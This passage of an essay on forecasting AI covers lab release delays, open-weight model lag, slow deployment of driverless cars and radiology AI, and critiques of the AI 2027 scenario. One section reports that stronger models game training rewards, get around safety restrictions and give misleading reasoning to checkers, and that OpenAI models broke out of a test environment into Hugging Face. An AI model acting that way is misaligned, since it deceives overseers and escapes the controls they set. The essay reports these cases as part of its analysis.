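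Most of the dates are firm, but the starting points for GPT-4 and o1 are less so. They come from Buck's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The o1 figure counts from when "Q*", the early work behind the model, already existed, so ten months probably overstates how long OpenAI held something it could have released. The figures for GPT-2, Sora and o3 understate the holding time, because OpenAI must have had each model for some time before announcing it.

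Seven famous models are also a poor sample of all models. People remember GPT-2 and Sora partly because the public had to wait for them. Epoch AI's table of model releases lists the same publication and release date for each of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Staff must have used these models before release, but outsiders can't tell for how long without documents. The typical delay before releasing a routine new version is probably well under seven months.

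### Why laboratories wait

Safety work accounts for part of the delay. OpenAI said it had spent six months adjusting GPT-4's behaviour, helped by people who tried to make it misbehave. Anthropic spent the spring of 2026 improving the safeguards that would let it release a Mythos-class model. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a trick that would defeat Fable 5's classifiers on any request, and found none. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers were still too strict and would block some harmless requests, which it had accepted so it could release the model sooner. A company can therefore shorten the delay by using cruder safeguards.

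Fear of misuse was the main reason for withholding Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, named GPT-2 as the only earlier model that a company had not released to the public at first. He thought the fear had been vaguer then, because nobody knew what a flood of machine-written text would do. But OpenAI did publish the smallest of GPT-2's four versions the day it announced the model. It released larger ones in May and August 2019 while it watched for abuse, and the full model in November.

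The cost of running a model can also delay its release. The Decoder reported that leaked Anthropic drafts called Mythos "very expensive for us to serve" and said the company wanted to make the model much more efficient before a general release. Fable 5 eventually cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview. A laboratory can demonstrate an expensive model long before it can sell it, as Google did with its Olympiad model.

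Scarce chips can delay a release even after a company has set a price. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only the first two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay extra until the company had enough computing capacity. It also suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a while before restoring it, so even a general release is not always permanent.

Competition gives laboratories a reason to release sooner, because one that waits risks losing customers to a rival with a similar model. OpenAI's lead had shrunk a good deal since ChatGPT, and Buck thought the company could probably no longer risk holding back a leading model for seven months. Competition also gives companies a reason to keep their methods secret, but rivals usually work them out, as other laboratories did when they built their own reasoning models soon after o1.

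### Shorter gaps by 2025, and the dispute of 2026

By 2025 there was a good case that laboratories were releasing models sooner after building them. The four cases in the table that began before late 2024 took seven to ten months, and o3 took less than four. The Olympiad gold case took almost seven, but it began as a research experiment that was slow and expensive to run. Buck noted that companies were now releasing models fairly soon after finishing training and tests. He estimated that all of an AI company employee's private information, including how the company trains its models and makes them safe, was worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The company staff he asked gave similar answers, but he called for a proper survey.

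Buck also described how the trend could reverse. If one company pulled clearly ahead, perhaps because its AI was speeding up its research, it would be under less pressure to release its best models and could keep them for its researchers.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a stronger internal model that it called "Model 2". Staff used it heavily for programming and generating data, but the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) added that a "Model 1", roughly equal to Mythos, would not be widely deployed either.

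Neither model is proof that Anthropic was hiding a breakthrough. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't plan to release, and Model 2's improvement was smaller than the jump to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic was less sure than before how strong its models were, because its most concrete tests no longer detected the improvements.

OpenAI's slowdown that summer was shorter than it first sounded. The company delayed its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's own rules. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that on 18 August the company also said it was pausing some other work on models. Two weeks later, OpenAI said Astra had reached the critical level but would be released broadly soon, with its strongest hacking abilities limited at first to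 trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). People outside the company were using Astra by October.

An Axios report on 24 November, based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI, suggested a wider gap. According to Yeni Safak's *Models seen as too powerful to release*, many employees thought the companies' strongest unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

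The employees had two main worries. Laboratories train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and stronger models get better at earning the reward in unintended ways, including by getting around safety restrictions. Laboratories also check models by reading their written reasoning, but the strongest models were reportedly giving misleading explanations to satisfy the checkers.

If those worries are right, keeping a model inside the company solves only part of the problem. The model would still work on the company's own computers and research, and it could tamper with both. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into parts of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*. The spokesperson added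 that Anthropic might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions a compromise under discussion that would have companies offer their strongest models only inside products for businesses, scientists and mathematicians. It would then be hard to measure how long a laboratory held a model before releasing it, because the public might benefit from the model's results for years without being able to use it directly.

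Outsiders disagreed about how much difference restraint would make. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought the company's August pause was a good sign, because it mattered that laboratories took enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to check a model's behaviour from the inside. An analyst warned that Anthropic would probably reach human-level AI first if the other companies slowed down and it did not.

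The November report relies on anonymous sources and gives no dates from which to calculate a gap. The known gaps for 2026 are short, but their median leaves out every model that is still awaiting release or will never be released. If laboratories are withholding their best models for longer, the table will show this only after those models are released.

Months also stopped being a good measure of how far ahead the laboratories were. The length of the tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, doubled about every seven months over the long run, so the seven-month wait for GPT-4 was about one doubling. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the wait of three and a half months for Mythos was also about one doubling, so the public was about as far behind even though the wait had halved. A seven-month wait at that pace would leave the public with models that could handle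 tasks only about a quarter as long as the laboratory's own models could.

### When downloadable models catch up

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. The strongest of these open-weight models come out later than the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service.

| Date of Epoch AI's finding | What it measured | How far open-weight models trailed |
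| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects these findings. The general figure for the lag rose by only a month, and the two later measurements cover narrow skills, so the findings don't show that the lag doubled in a year. But the general figure may understate how far behind open-weight models are. Epoch AI put the average difference in score at 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other.

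If a laboratory takes seven months to release a model and downloadable models take another four to seven months to match it, anyone who depends on downloadable models is 11 to 14 months behind the laboratory. The delay can be longer for people who run models on their own computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI of up to a year earlier.

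Downloadable models also limit how long a company can protect the public by withholding an ability. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in cybersecurity implies that withholding a model's hacking skills gives defenders about half a year before others can download a similar model without the developer's classifiers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, the skill that worried Anthropic in Mythos Preview, but an attacker can do damage with either.

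The lag could grow if the best models stay private. Open-weight developers probably rely a good deal on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. They can't distill a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use, and Fable 5's classifiers are also designed to block large-scale copying.

### How much foresight an author could gain

The author in the earlier example, who finishes a manuscript in October 2027 for publication in July 2028, might hear from friends at a laboratory about a model that has just finished training. With the median gap of seven months, the laboratory would release that model in May 2028, two months before the book comes out. Most of the gaps in the table are shorter than the time it takes to produce a book, so an author's inside knowledge is usually public by the time readers have the book.

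The typical reader opens this book in January 2030, 27 months after the author finished writing. A model released that month after a seven-month wait will have finished training around June 2029, 20 months into that period. It didn't exist in October 2027, so nobody at the laboratory could have described it. A ten-month wait would still leave 17 months to forecast. If Buck's 2.5 months is a better guide to what insiders know, the author has to forecast more than 24 of the 27 months.

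Buck points out that ChatGPT's reception surprised even the people who had worked on it, and that DeepSeek's V3 model was much better than most employees of American companies seem to have expected. These insiders could test their own models, but they could not know what a competitor was about to release or how the public would react.

Public announcements, system cards and risk reports give an outside author some of the foresight that insiders have. For example, anyone who read about the Olympiad result in July 2025 could have correctly predicted that subscribers would have gold-level mathematics within a year. But such predictions reach only a few months ahead, and they work best for software, since uses that depend on machinery, hospitals or roads can take many years longer.

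If laboratories do start keeping their best models to themselves, an author will also have to say whose AI a forecast is about. Suppose the release gap grows to a year and task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months. Readers in January 2030 would then be using models that handle tasks a tenth as long as the laboratories' own models can. The author would need one date for when a laboratory will have an AI that can do a year's work, and a later date for when readers will be able to use one.

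## Why some demonstrations take a decade to become products

Laboratories release most language models within months of building them, but other kinds of AI have taken far longer to get from a successful demonstration to a product. In 1995 a computer steered a minivan nearly all the way across the United States, yet driverless taxis did not become common in even one large city until almost 30 years later.

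Much of that time goes into making the technology reliable. A product has to work for strangers in conditions its makers didn't choose, without the expert who can step in during a demonstration. Developers may then need permission from a regulator, and their customers may need an insurer to cover the risk, though chatbots have mostly needed neither permission nor insurance. Once the product is publicly available, there is an adoption lag before it comes into ordinary use, while people learn what it is good for and rearrange their work around it.

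The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into similar stages. According to the law review blog Jotwell, invention is the basic scientific or engineering advance, innovation turns it into a useful tool, and diffusion is the social process by which the tool comes into wide use. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. In his conference slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps with AI, and later adaptation. He also points to a "big gap between models and products", because tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful. Most AI news is about inventions, so an author who relies on it will tend to expect products and their wide use too early.

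### Driverless cars

In 1989 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh road-tested a neural network, a program that learns from examples, in a converted Army ambulance, according to Roos on the History Channel's website. Six years later two Carnegie Mellon researchers, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, set out for San Diego in a Pontiac minivan. Their new program followed lane markings, road edges and the ruts left by other cars. Crowe (2015) published Jochem's account of the trip in *Back to the Future*. The computer steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%. The team had built the system in about four months for under $20,000.

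The researchers had to steer the other 52 miles themselves because of low sun, shadows and new tarmac without lane markings, and they could not know in advance when they would have to take over. This kept the system from being a product. A computer that leaves one mile in 55 to a person needs a person in the car the whole time, so a taxi company would still have to pay a driver.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) quotes Pomerleau as saying that in 1995 the team expected full autonomy in 10 to 20 years. By 2015 he thought commercial vehicles were "probably five or 10 years" away. The later estimate was about right for taxis in a few cities, but the earlier one was too soon by most of a decade. These were careful forecasts by people who knew the technology well, and company executives did much worse. The roboticist Rodney Brooks tracks 20 predictions that executives had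 made by 2017. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) reports that 18 of them had fallen due and none of those had come true.

General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was the first company to run a regular driverless taxi service in the centre of a major American city, San Francisco. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and closed the company in December 2024. That left Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, well ahead of its competitors.

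Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. According to Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, it was giving over 400,000 rides a week by February 2026 and operated in 15 American cities by late October. That is a lot for a technology people had nearly given up on, but 15 million rides a year is only one for every 23 Americans. Waymo had planned to enter more than 20 new cities in 2026, but with two months left it had opened in about nine. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

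California publishes the most detailed figures. Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, which was 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). But growth had slowed, and the weekly figure was only 8% above April's. Waymo had kept its cars off the freeways for more than two months that summer. Its cars drove nearly half their miles in the third quarter without a passenger.

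All three delays still affect the service. Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car about four times for every 100 rides in the third quarter, or once every 200 miles. That is much less often than the "every few miles" that Brooks reported as the common belief in January, although the California figure may leave out cars that got advice without stopping. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes asked staff to confirm, and so many asked at once that cars blocked junctions while they waited for an answer.

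Regulators give permission for driverless cars one region at a time. In August 2026 the California regulator approved an expansion that took Waymo's reporting area from five counties to 18, and Waymo said it would fill the new area gradually. Other people have also had to change how they work. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its cars, and it pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

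### Reading medical scans

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people "should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years. He also said it might take ten (Quartz, 2023), though people often leave out that part of the remark.

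Ten years later, his prediction about ability looks partly right. In 2017, a year after he spoke, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in Works in Progress. By early 2026, American regulators had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them for radiology (Knowable Magazine, 2026).

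Hospitals still wanted more radiologists. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Average pay that year was $520,000 according to Works in Progress, and $571,000 according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Knowable Magazine expects the number of radiologists to grow by at least 26% over the next three decades. The technicians who operate the scanners are also in short supply. The San Francisco Bay Area was 600 short in November 2026, according to Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*.

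One reason is that models do worse in a new hospital than in the one where their developers trained them. Scanners, settings and patients differ, and accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points. Developers also tend to train on clear images with an agreed diagnosis, which are the ones doctors find easiest. Newer models that write a whole report instead of looking for a single disease also do worse in new places. SimonMed (2026), an American chain of imaging centres, tested one trained on more than five million chest X-rays. It caught 63% of the small growths called nodules. After further training on 150,000 of SimonMed's scans, it caught 81%, with slightly more false alarms.

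The law also treats a tool that advises a doctor differently from one that replaces the doctor. American regulators ask the developer of an advisory tool to show that it performs as well as products already on sale. A tool that works alone must also recognise and reject any scan it can't handle. Even then, many insurers won't cover a diagnosis that no doctor has checked, and one offers a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital without that cover can't let software sign reports, however accurate it is.

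Radiologists also do more than interpret images. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time on interpretation. A reader of the article objected that the other 64% included meals, teaching and surgical procedures that many radiologists never do, so the share spent on interpretation is probably higher for the kind of radiologist Hinton had in mind. Faster reading also leads to more scans to read. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one Canadian hospital became 98% more productive at reading CT scans. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%, and no radiologists lost their jobs.

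Wide use doesn't prove that a tool works. In 1998, regulators approved software to help doctors read mammograms. Medicare paid extra for its use from 2001, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of American mammograms, which is fast adoption for medicine. But in a study of 43 clinics, those that bought the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Doctors seem to have trusted it too much. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while those who read the same films unaided found 68%. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

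Today's tools do better in some jobs. SimonMed says the average wait for a report on a suspected fracture fell from about two days in 2022 to under eight hours in 2025 because software moved those scans to the front of the queue. Radiologists still read the scans. In 2024, eight years after Hinton's remark, an investigation estimated that 48% of radiologists used AI.

Hinton now calls his forecast "way early". In a June 2026 interview that Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) transcribes, he explained that he hadn't expected cheaper reading to lead to more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on one former student, a radiologist who only read scans because he didn't much like people. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, according to Business Today's *AI job losses or new opportunities* (2026).

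The economist Joshua Gans, who was present when Hinton spoke in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would be able to do the diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on what AI could do, but his advice also depended on insurance, hospital staffing and how many scans patients would want, which he knew much less about.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks thinks that new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and changes to the whole economy each move at their own pace, and that forecasters go wrong when they see fast research and assume the rest will keep up. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions to test this, most in the form "not before" a given year, and he has graded them every January since.

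| Prediction from January 2018 | Not before | Where it stands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | 2028 | Waymo in 15 cities, October 2026 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo looks like this, but Brooks does not count it |
| Electric cars reach 30% of American car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in the first nine months of 2025 |
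| A laboratory robot carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door | 2025 | No demonstration by January 2026 |
| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 | Language models, in 2023 |

Many readers found Brooks's list of predictions gloomy in 2018, but he now thinks he was, if anything, a little too optimistic. He has done well partly because a prediction such as "not before 2028" can fail only if the event happens early, so a forecaster who picks distant dates will usually look right. Brooks grades himself more strictly than this form requires, marking himself down when an event is running far behind the date he gave.

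He is probably right that Waymo will be in fewer than 50 cities at the end of 2027. In January 2026 he expected it to reach ten cities by the end of that year, and it was in 15 two months early. But even if by the end of 2027 it has opened in all 15 cities that it lists as next, it will be in 30.

The prediction for 2032 is harder to grade. Brooks accepts that passengers in San Francisco already had something that "looks and feels like" the service he described, but he refuses to call it driverless because remote staff help the cars. That matters a great deal to an investor, because remote staff cost money. A general reader who wants to know whether a taxi will turn up without a driver would say Brooks was eight years off.

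Brooks's argument is strongest for machines that have to move around in the world. One maker of humanoid robots has promised to have them in 10% of American homes by 2030, and he points out that no technology has ever spread at anything like that rate. By comparison, launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by about 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very fast for something so complex.

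A forecast can take decades to come true. In *AI*, a column for a manufacturing magazine, Brooks (1988) mocked a 1949 book, written when electronic computers were new, for its vision of machines working as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. When he republished the column in 2025, he noted that dictation and translation had arrived, on machines around 100 billion times faster than those of 1949. The book was right about the direction of computing but useless for predicting when these uses would arrive.

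### What spread quickly

Chatbots are the main evidence against treating slow deployment as a general rule. Google's Gemini app had reached 1 billion users by October 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT came out, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) describes it as Alphabet's fastest-growing product. The figure doesn't show how often people use the app, and Google could promote it to everyone who already used its search engine. But Waymo, which Alphabet also owns and which started earlier, had given 20 million rides in total by February 2026.

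A chatbot avoids most of what held back the cars and the scans. People already own the phone or computer they need, and one person can start using a chatbot without asking anyone. A driverless car has to work without a person checking it, but people usually check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, so the chatbot can be useful while it is still often wrong.

Coding tools have similar advantages. A programmer can try one in an afternoon and can often see at once whether the code works by running it. Brooks calls the present boom the craziest he has seen in 50 years, yet he credited coding assistants with real progress during 2025. Businesses are also paying for AI on a large scale. Google's cloud computing revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly because of demand for AI, though some of that money probably came from AI companies renting computers.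 Forecasters who underestimated AI companies' revenue may have had slower technologies in mind.

Organisations can also move quickly when they control the whole process. Machines make 94% of content moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, according to Works in Progress. Meta, which owns both, needed no regulator's approval and could accept some wrong decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor called diffusion a distant goal for generative AI, which is hard to reconcile with its billion users. Adaptation, a later stage in their account, has gone more slowly. In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, more than a quarter of doctors had received no training in AI and only 11% had received a lot, though many of them have probably used a chatbot at home.

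### The long nose

Bill Buxton, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *The Long Nose of Innovation* (2008) that most of the work behind a new technology happens long before the public hears of it. He called this early stretch the "long nose". His example was the computer mouse. Two engineers built the first one in about 1965, a company first sold a computer with a mouse in 1980, and the mouse became standard only with Windows 95, 30 years after its invention. A colleague had traced a number of computing technologies from their beginnings until each supported a billion-dollar industry, which typically took 20 years. Buxton concluded that anything that would matter greatly in the next ten years was already at least ten years old.

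If Buxton was right, an author could find the next decade's important technologies by reading old papers. But someone who applied his rule in January 2018 would have excluded the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, because it was only seven months old. Google researchers had published it in June 2017, five years and five months before ChatGPT came out.

Transformers easily fit Buxton's rule if we count from the earlier work on neural networks that they build on. The simple artificial neurons inside them date from about 1960, and researchers had worked out the usual method of training neural networks by the early 1980s. But almost any invention builds on ideas that old. An author who told readers in 2018 that neural networks would matter would have been right, but would not have helped them expect ChatGPT.

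Buxton's rule comes from a list of technologies that had to wait for something else. People couldn't use a mouse at home until they had a computer there. By 2022 the phones, internet connections and data centres that chatbots needed were in place, and the companies selling them passed a billion dollars in yearly revenue within seven years of the transformer paper, about a third of the time Buxton considered typical. Driverless cars fit his rule much better. It is 31 years since the drive to San Diego, and the industry still loses money.

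Brooks made a weaker version of the claim in 2018. He wrote that AI's next big thing would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and that people were already working on it and had published papers about it. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models, but the transformer paper was already out. This version is more useful for a forecast of two or three years, because most of what readers use in January 2030 will rest on ideas published by October 2027, when the author finishes. It is hard to know which of the thousands of papers will matter.

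### One forecast, two dates

An author should therefore forecast a capability and its ordinary use as two claims with two dates. Hinton would have been half right if people had graded the two claims separately. Readers will take "AI will read X-rays by 2029" as a prediction about their own hospital. It is better to write that by 2029 a model will be able to draft reports on routine chest X-rays as accurately as a radiologist, and then to say when most hospitals will use one and whether a doctor will still sign the report.

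The claim about capability needs a success rate and a setting. The computer on the drive to San Diego was 98.2% successful on motorways with two experts aboard, so "cars can now drive themselves" would have been a poor summary. The claim about use needs a share of people or organisations, because "widely used" could mean 48% of radiologists or 98% of moderation decisions.

The time between a demonstration and a product depends on how much harm an error does, whether the user would notice it, whose permission the product needs, and whether one person can start using it alone. If mistakes do little harm, nobody has to approve the product, and people can try it by themselves, it may follow the demonstration within months. If a hospital or a city has to agree, the product will often arrive after people have stopped reading the book, unless some hospitals or cities are already using it when the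 author finishes writing. More capable AI would shorten the work of making products reliable, but it would do less to shorten the wait for insurers and regulators.

Slow adoption makes the second claim easier to forecast. A product that will be routine in hospitals in January 2030 will probably have regulatory approval by October 2027, and approvals are public. Waymo lists its next cities on its website. If its California rides kept growing by 50% a year, they would increase about 2.5-fold in 27 months. The length of the tasks that AI models can complete would grow about 180-fold in the same period if it kept doubling every 3.6 months. An author who applied the second growth rate to taxis would predict that robots would be driving everyone in California well before the book went out of date.

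## Why near-term predictions get called science fiction

Readers may dismiss a forecast because of the date it gives for a new ability, even if it gives a later date for that ability's everyday use. On 28 March 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, as saying that talking to politicians and the public about AI that surpasses people "does instantly create this sort of immune reaction… it sounds like science fiction". He thought the world should prepare anyway, as it would if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030. The following week the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, and some readers reacted much as he had described.

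### What the phrase can mean

People who call a forecast science fiction may mean that it resembles a story, that it is very unlikely, or that the forecaster hasn't explained how it would come about. Resembling a story is not a valid objection, because novelists wrote about moon landings, which later happened, as well as time travel, which hasn't. Low probability and a missing mechanism are real objections, although people can sometimes extend a trend correctly without knowing what drives it.

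The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He compared it to a thriller, Michael Crichton's novels and *Star Trek*, and suggested that Netflix buy the rights. Most of this is teasing, but he also thought the storytelling covered up gaps. For example, instead of explaining how the company built its third AI system, the story moves to the White House, where the president is briefed on it.

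Marcus supposed that the scenario needed eight unlikely things to happen and gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous. Multiplying them gave about 4 in 100 billion, and he concluded that an asteroid was far more likely to hit him than the scenario was to happen.

That multiplication works only if the steps are independent, which Marcus said he was assuming for simplicity. They clearly aren't, because a company whose AI is already excellent at AI research is more likely to solve the next problem. If the first step has a 5% chance, and each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a chance of about 1 in 2,600, which is ten million times higher than his figure. That is still tiny, and any story with that many steps will be improbable in its exact form. But a reader mostly wants to know whether AI will greatly speed up AI research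 in the next few years, and that could happen in many other ways.

Marcus had a better objection about mechanism. *AI 2027* has five AI systems, each stronger than the last, and he could not tell from it how the company got from one to the next. The second system improves every day because data centres full of its copies keep producing practice material. Marcus pointed out that developers can generate endless mathematics problems and check the answers, but cannot do the same for questions such as how a tariff would affect the world economy. His point has held up fairly well, since METR still found in November 2026 that models were much stronger on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones.

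Marcus did worse on timing. He thought there was only a small chance that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025, and he was probably right. But he expected such agents to stay in a "just a demo, still being debugged" phase for years, and by October 2026 METR was attributing most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

### The other critics of *AI 2027*

Almost a million people visited the website for the *AI 2027* scenario in its first few weeks. The team then published a summary of the criticism with its replies. Most of the critics it included had disputed particular steps in the scenario.

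Steve Newman applied Amdahl's law to the team's forecast. The law, a rule from computing, says that the parts of a job that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole job can go. The team had estimated that full superintelligence was about a hundred years of research away at the ordinary pace, and that AI would compress this into roughly a year, with a speed-up of 250 times. That speed-up requires that no more than 0.4% of the work stay at its old pace, even if everything else takes no time. If 5% stays at its old pace, the limit is 20 times. Newman thought there would be at least one such bottleneck. The team endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that once AI is better than the best human researchers, no task is left that only people can do. Greenblatt accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be a serious limit.

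Peter Johnson examined the calculations behind the dates and found that one part assumed growth so explosive that the starting point hardly mattered, and even "a sloth with an abacus" would have reached human-level AI within a few years. The criticism was damaging because it meant that the date came from an assumption rather than from data. The team admitted that it had built this part in a "quick-and-dirty way", but said it had relied more on a separate method.

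Other objections were about how large an effect would be. Azeem Azhar calculated that tariffs could make an advanced data centre 15 to 17% more expensive. The team replied that the computing behind the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it grows 17% in about six weeks. The presenter of the YouTube channel AI Explained expected models to beat people on every public benchmark by 2027 or 2028 and still fall short at work, partly because specialist companies own the data the models would need. Ramez Naam's later comparison of benchmarks with company records is consistent with this view.

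Two sceptics bet against the scenario. Diego Basch bet $100 that AI would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit risked $800 to win $100 on a bet that the scenario would turn out less accurate than Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 post about 2026, which makes sense only for someone at least 89% sure of winning.

One critic even found the story too ordinary. In the discussion of *AGI probably not 2027*, a scenario author agreed that the world after superintelligence would be stranger than the one they had described, but said they could not write down surprises that nobody had imagined yet. He also wished that critics would write their own scenarios, so that people could compare the scenarios directly.

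### Why fast growth sounds impossible

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index that ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years and asked them to predict its value five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so continuing the series gives about 22,000. Nine in ten gave an answer less than half that.

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a follow-up from 1978, describes the error with a simple model. People continued the series at a steady percentage rate, but their exponent was typically less than a fifth of the true one. If task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 180-fold in the 27 months between when a manuscript is finished and when its typical reader reads it. Somebody using a fifth of the true exponent would expect less than threefold growth and would find the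 correct projection absurd.

Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) found a similar result in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*. In April 2020, when epidemic curves were in the news every day, they showed 122 volunteers graphs of the first 20 days of an imaginary virus and asked for the number of cases on day 30. The volunteers still greatly underestimated the growth. Unlike in the 1975 experiment, the imaginary epidemics slowed slightly. The volunteers did much better with a logarithmic scale, on which steady growth is a straight line, and their estimates for the slowest-growing virus were about right.

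People also misjudge growth they have just lived through. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* describes a study in which participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days in March 2020. Their guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Someone who makes the same mistake about AI's growth since 2023 will start their forecast from too low a growth rate.

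The form in which people see the numbers makes a difference:

- Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people, who extended straight-line trends accurately but consistently underestimated exponential ones when the points were scattered, as scores of AI models are.
- *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes an outbreak that grows by 26% a day, from 974 cases to about a million in 30 days. People judged it better when they read that cases doubled every three days, although the two descriptions are equivalent. Knowing about the bias did not prevent it.
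- *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports much smaller errors when a series falls instead of rising, so readers may find it easier to follow the falling cost of a fixed task than the rising length of the tasks AI can do.

It is less clear how much this explains about AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of people failing to grasp exponential growth, and notes that in 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was 2062. But those forecasters may have doubted that more computing would produce general intelligence. The experts whose forecasts of task length in the spring of 2026 were too cautious certainly understood compound growth. They seem to have made a milder version of the same error, predicting exponential growth but at too low a rate.

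The opposite mistake is to assume that a fast trend will continue forever. Growth that will level off along an S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, and early data can't easily separate the two. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that the turning point, where growth starts to slow, had already passed. A standard S-shaped curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. If task length in hours had turned by the time Claude Opus 4.5 reached five hours in November 2025, it could never have passed ten hours. METR's figure a year later was 27 hours. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer their own forecast, and that warning still applies to the next three years.

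### Judging by products and films

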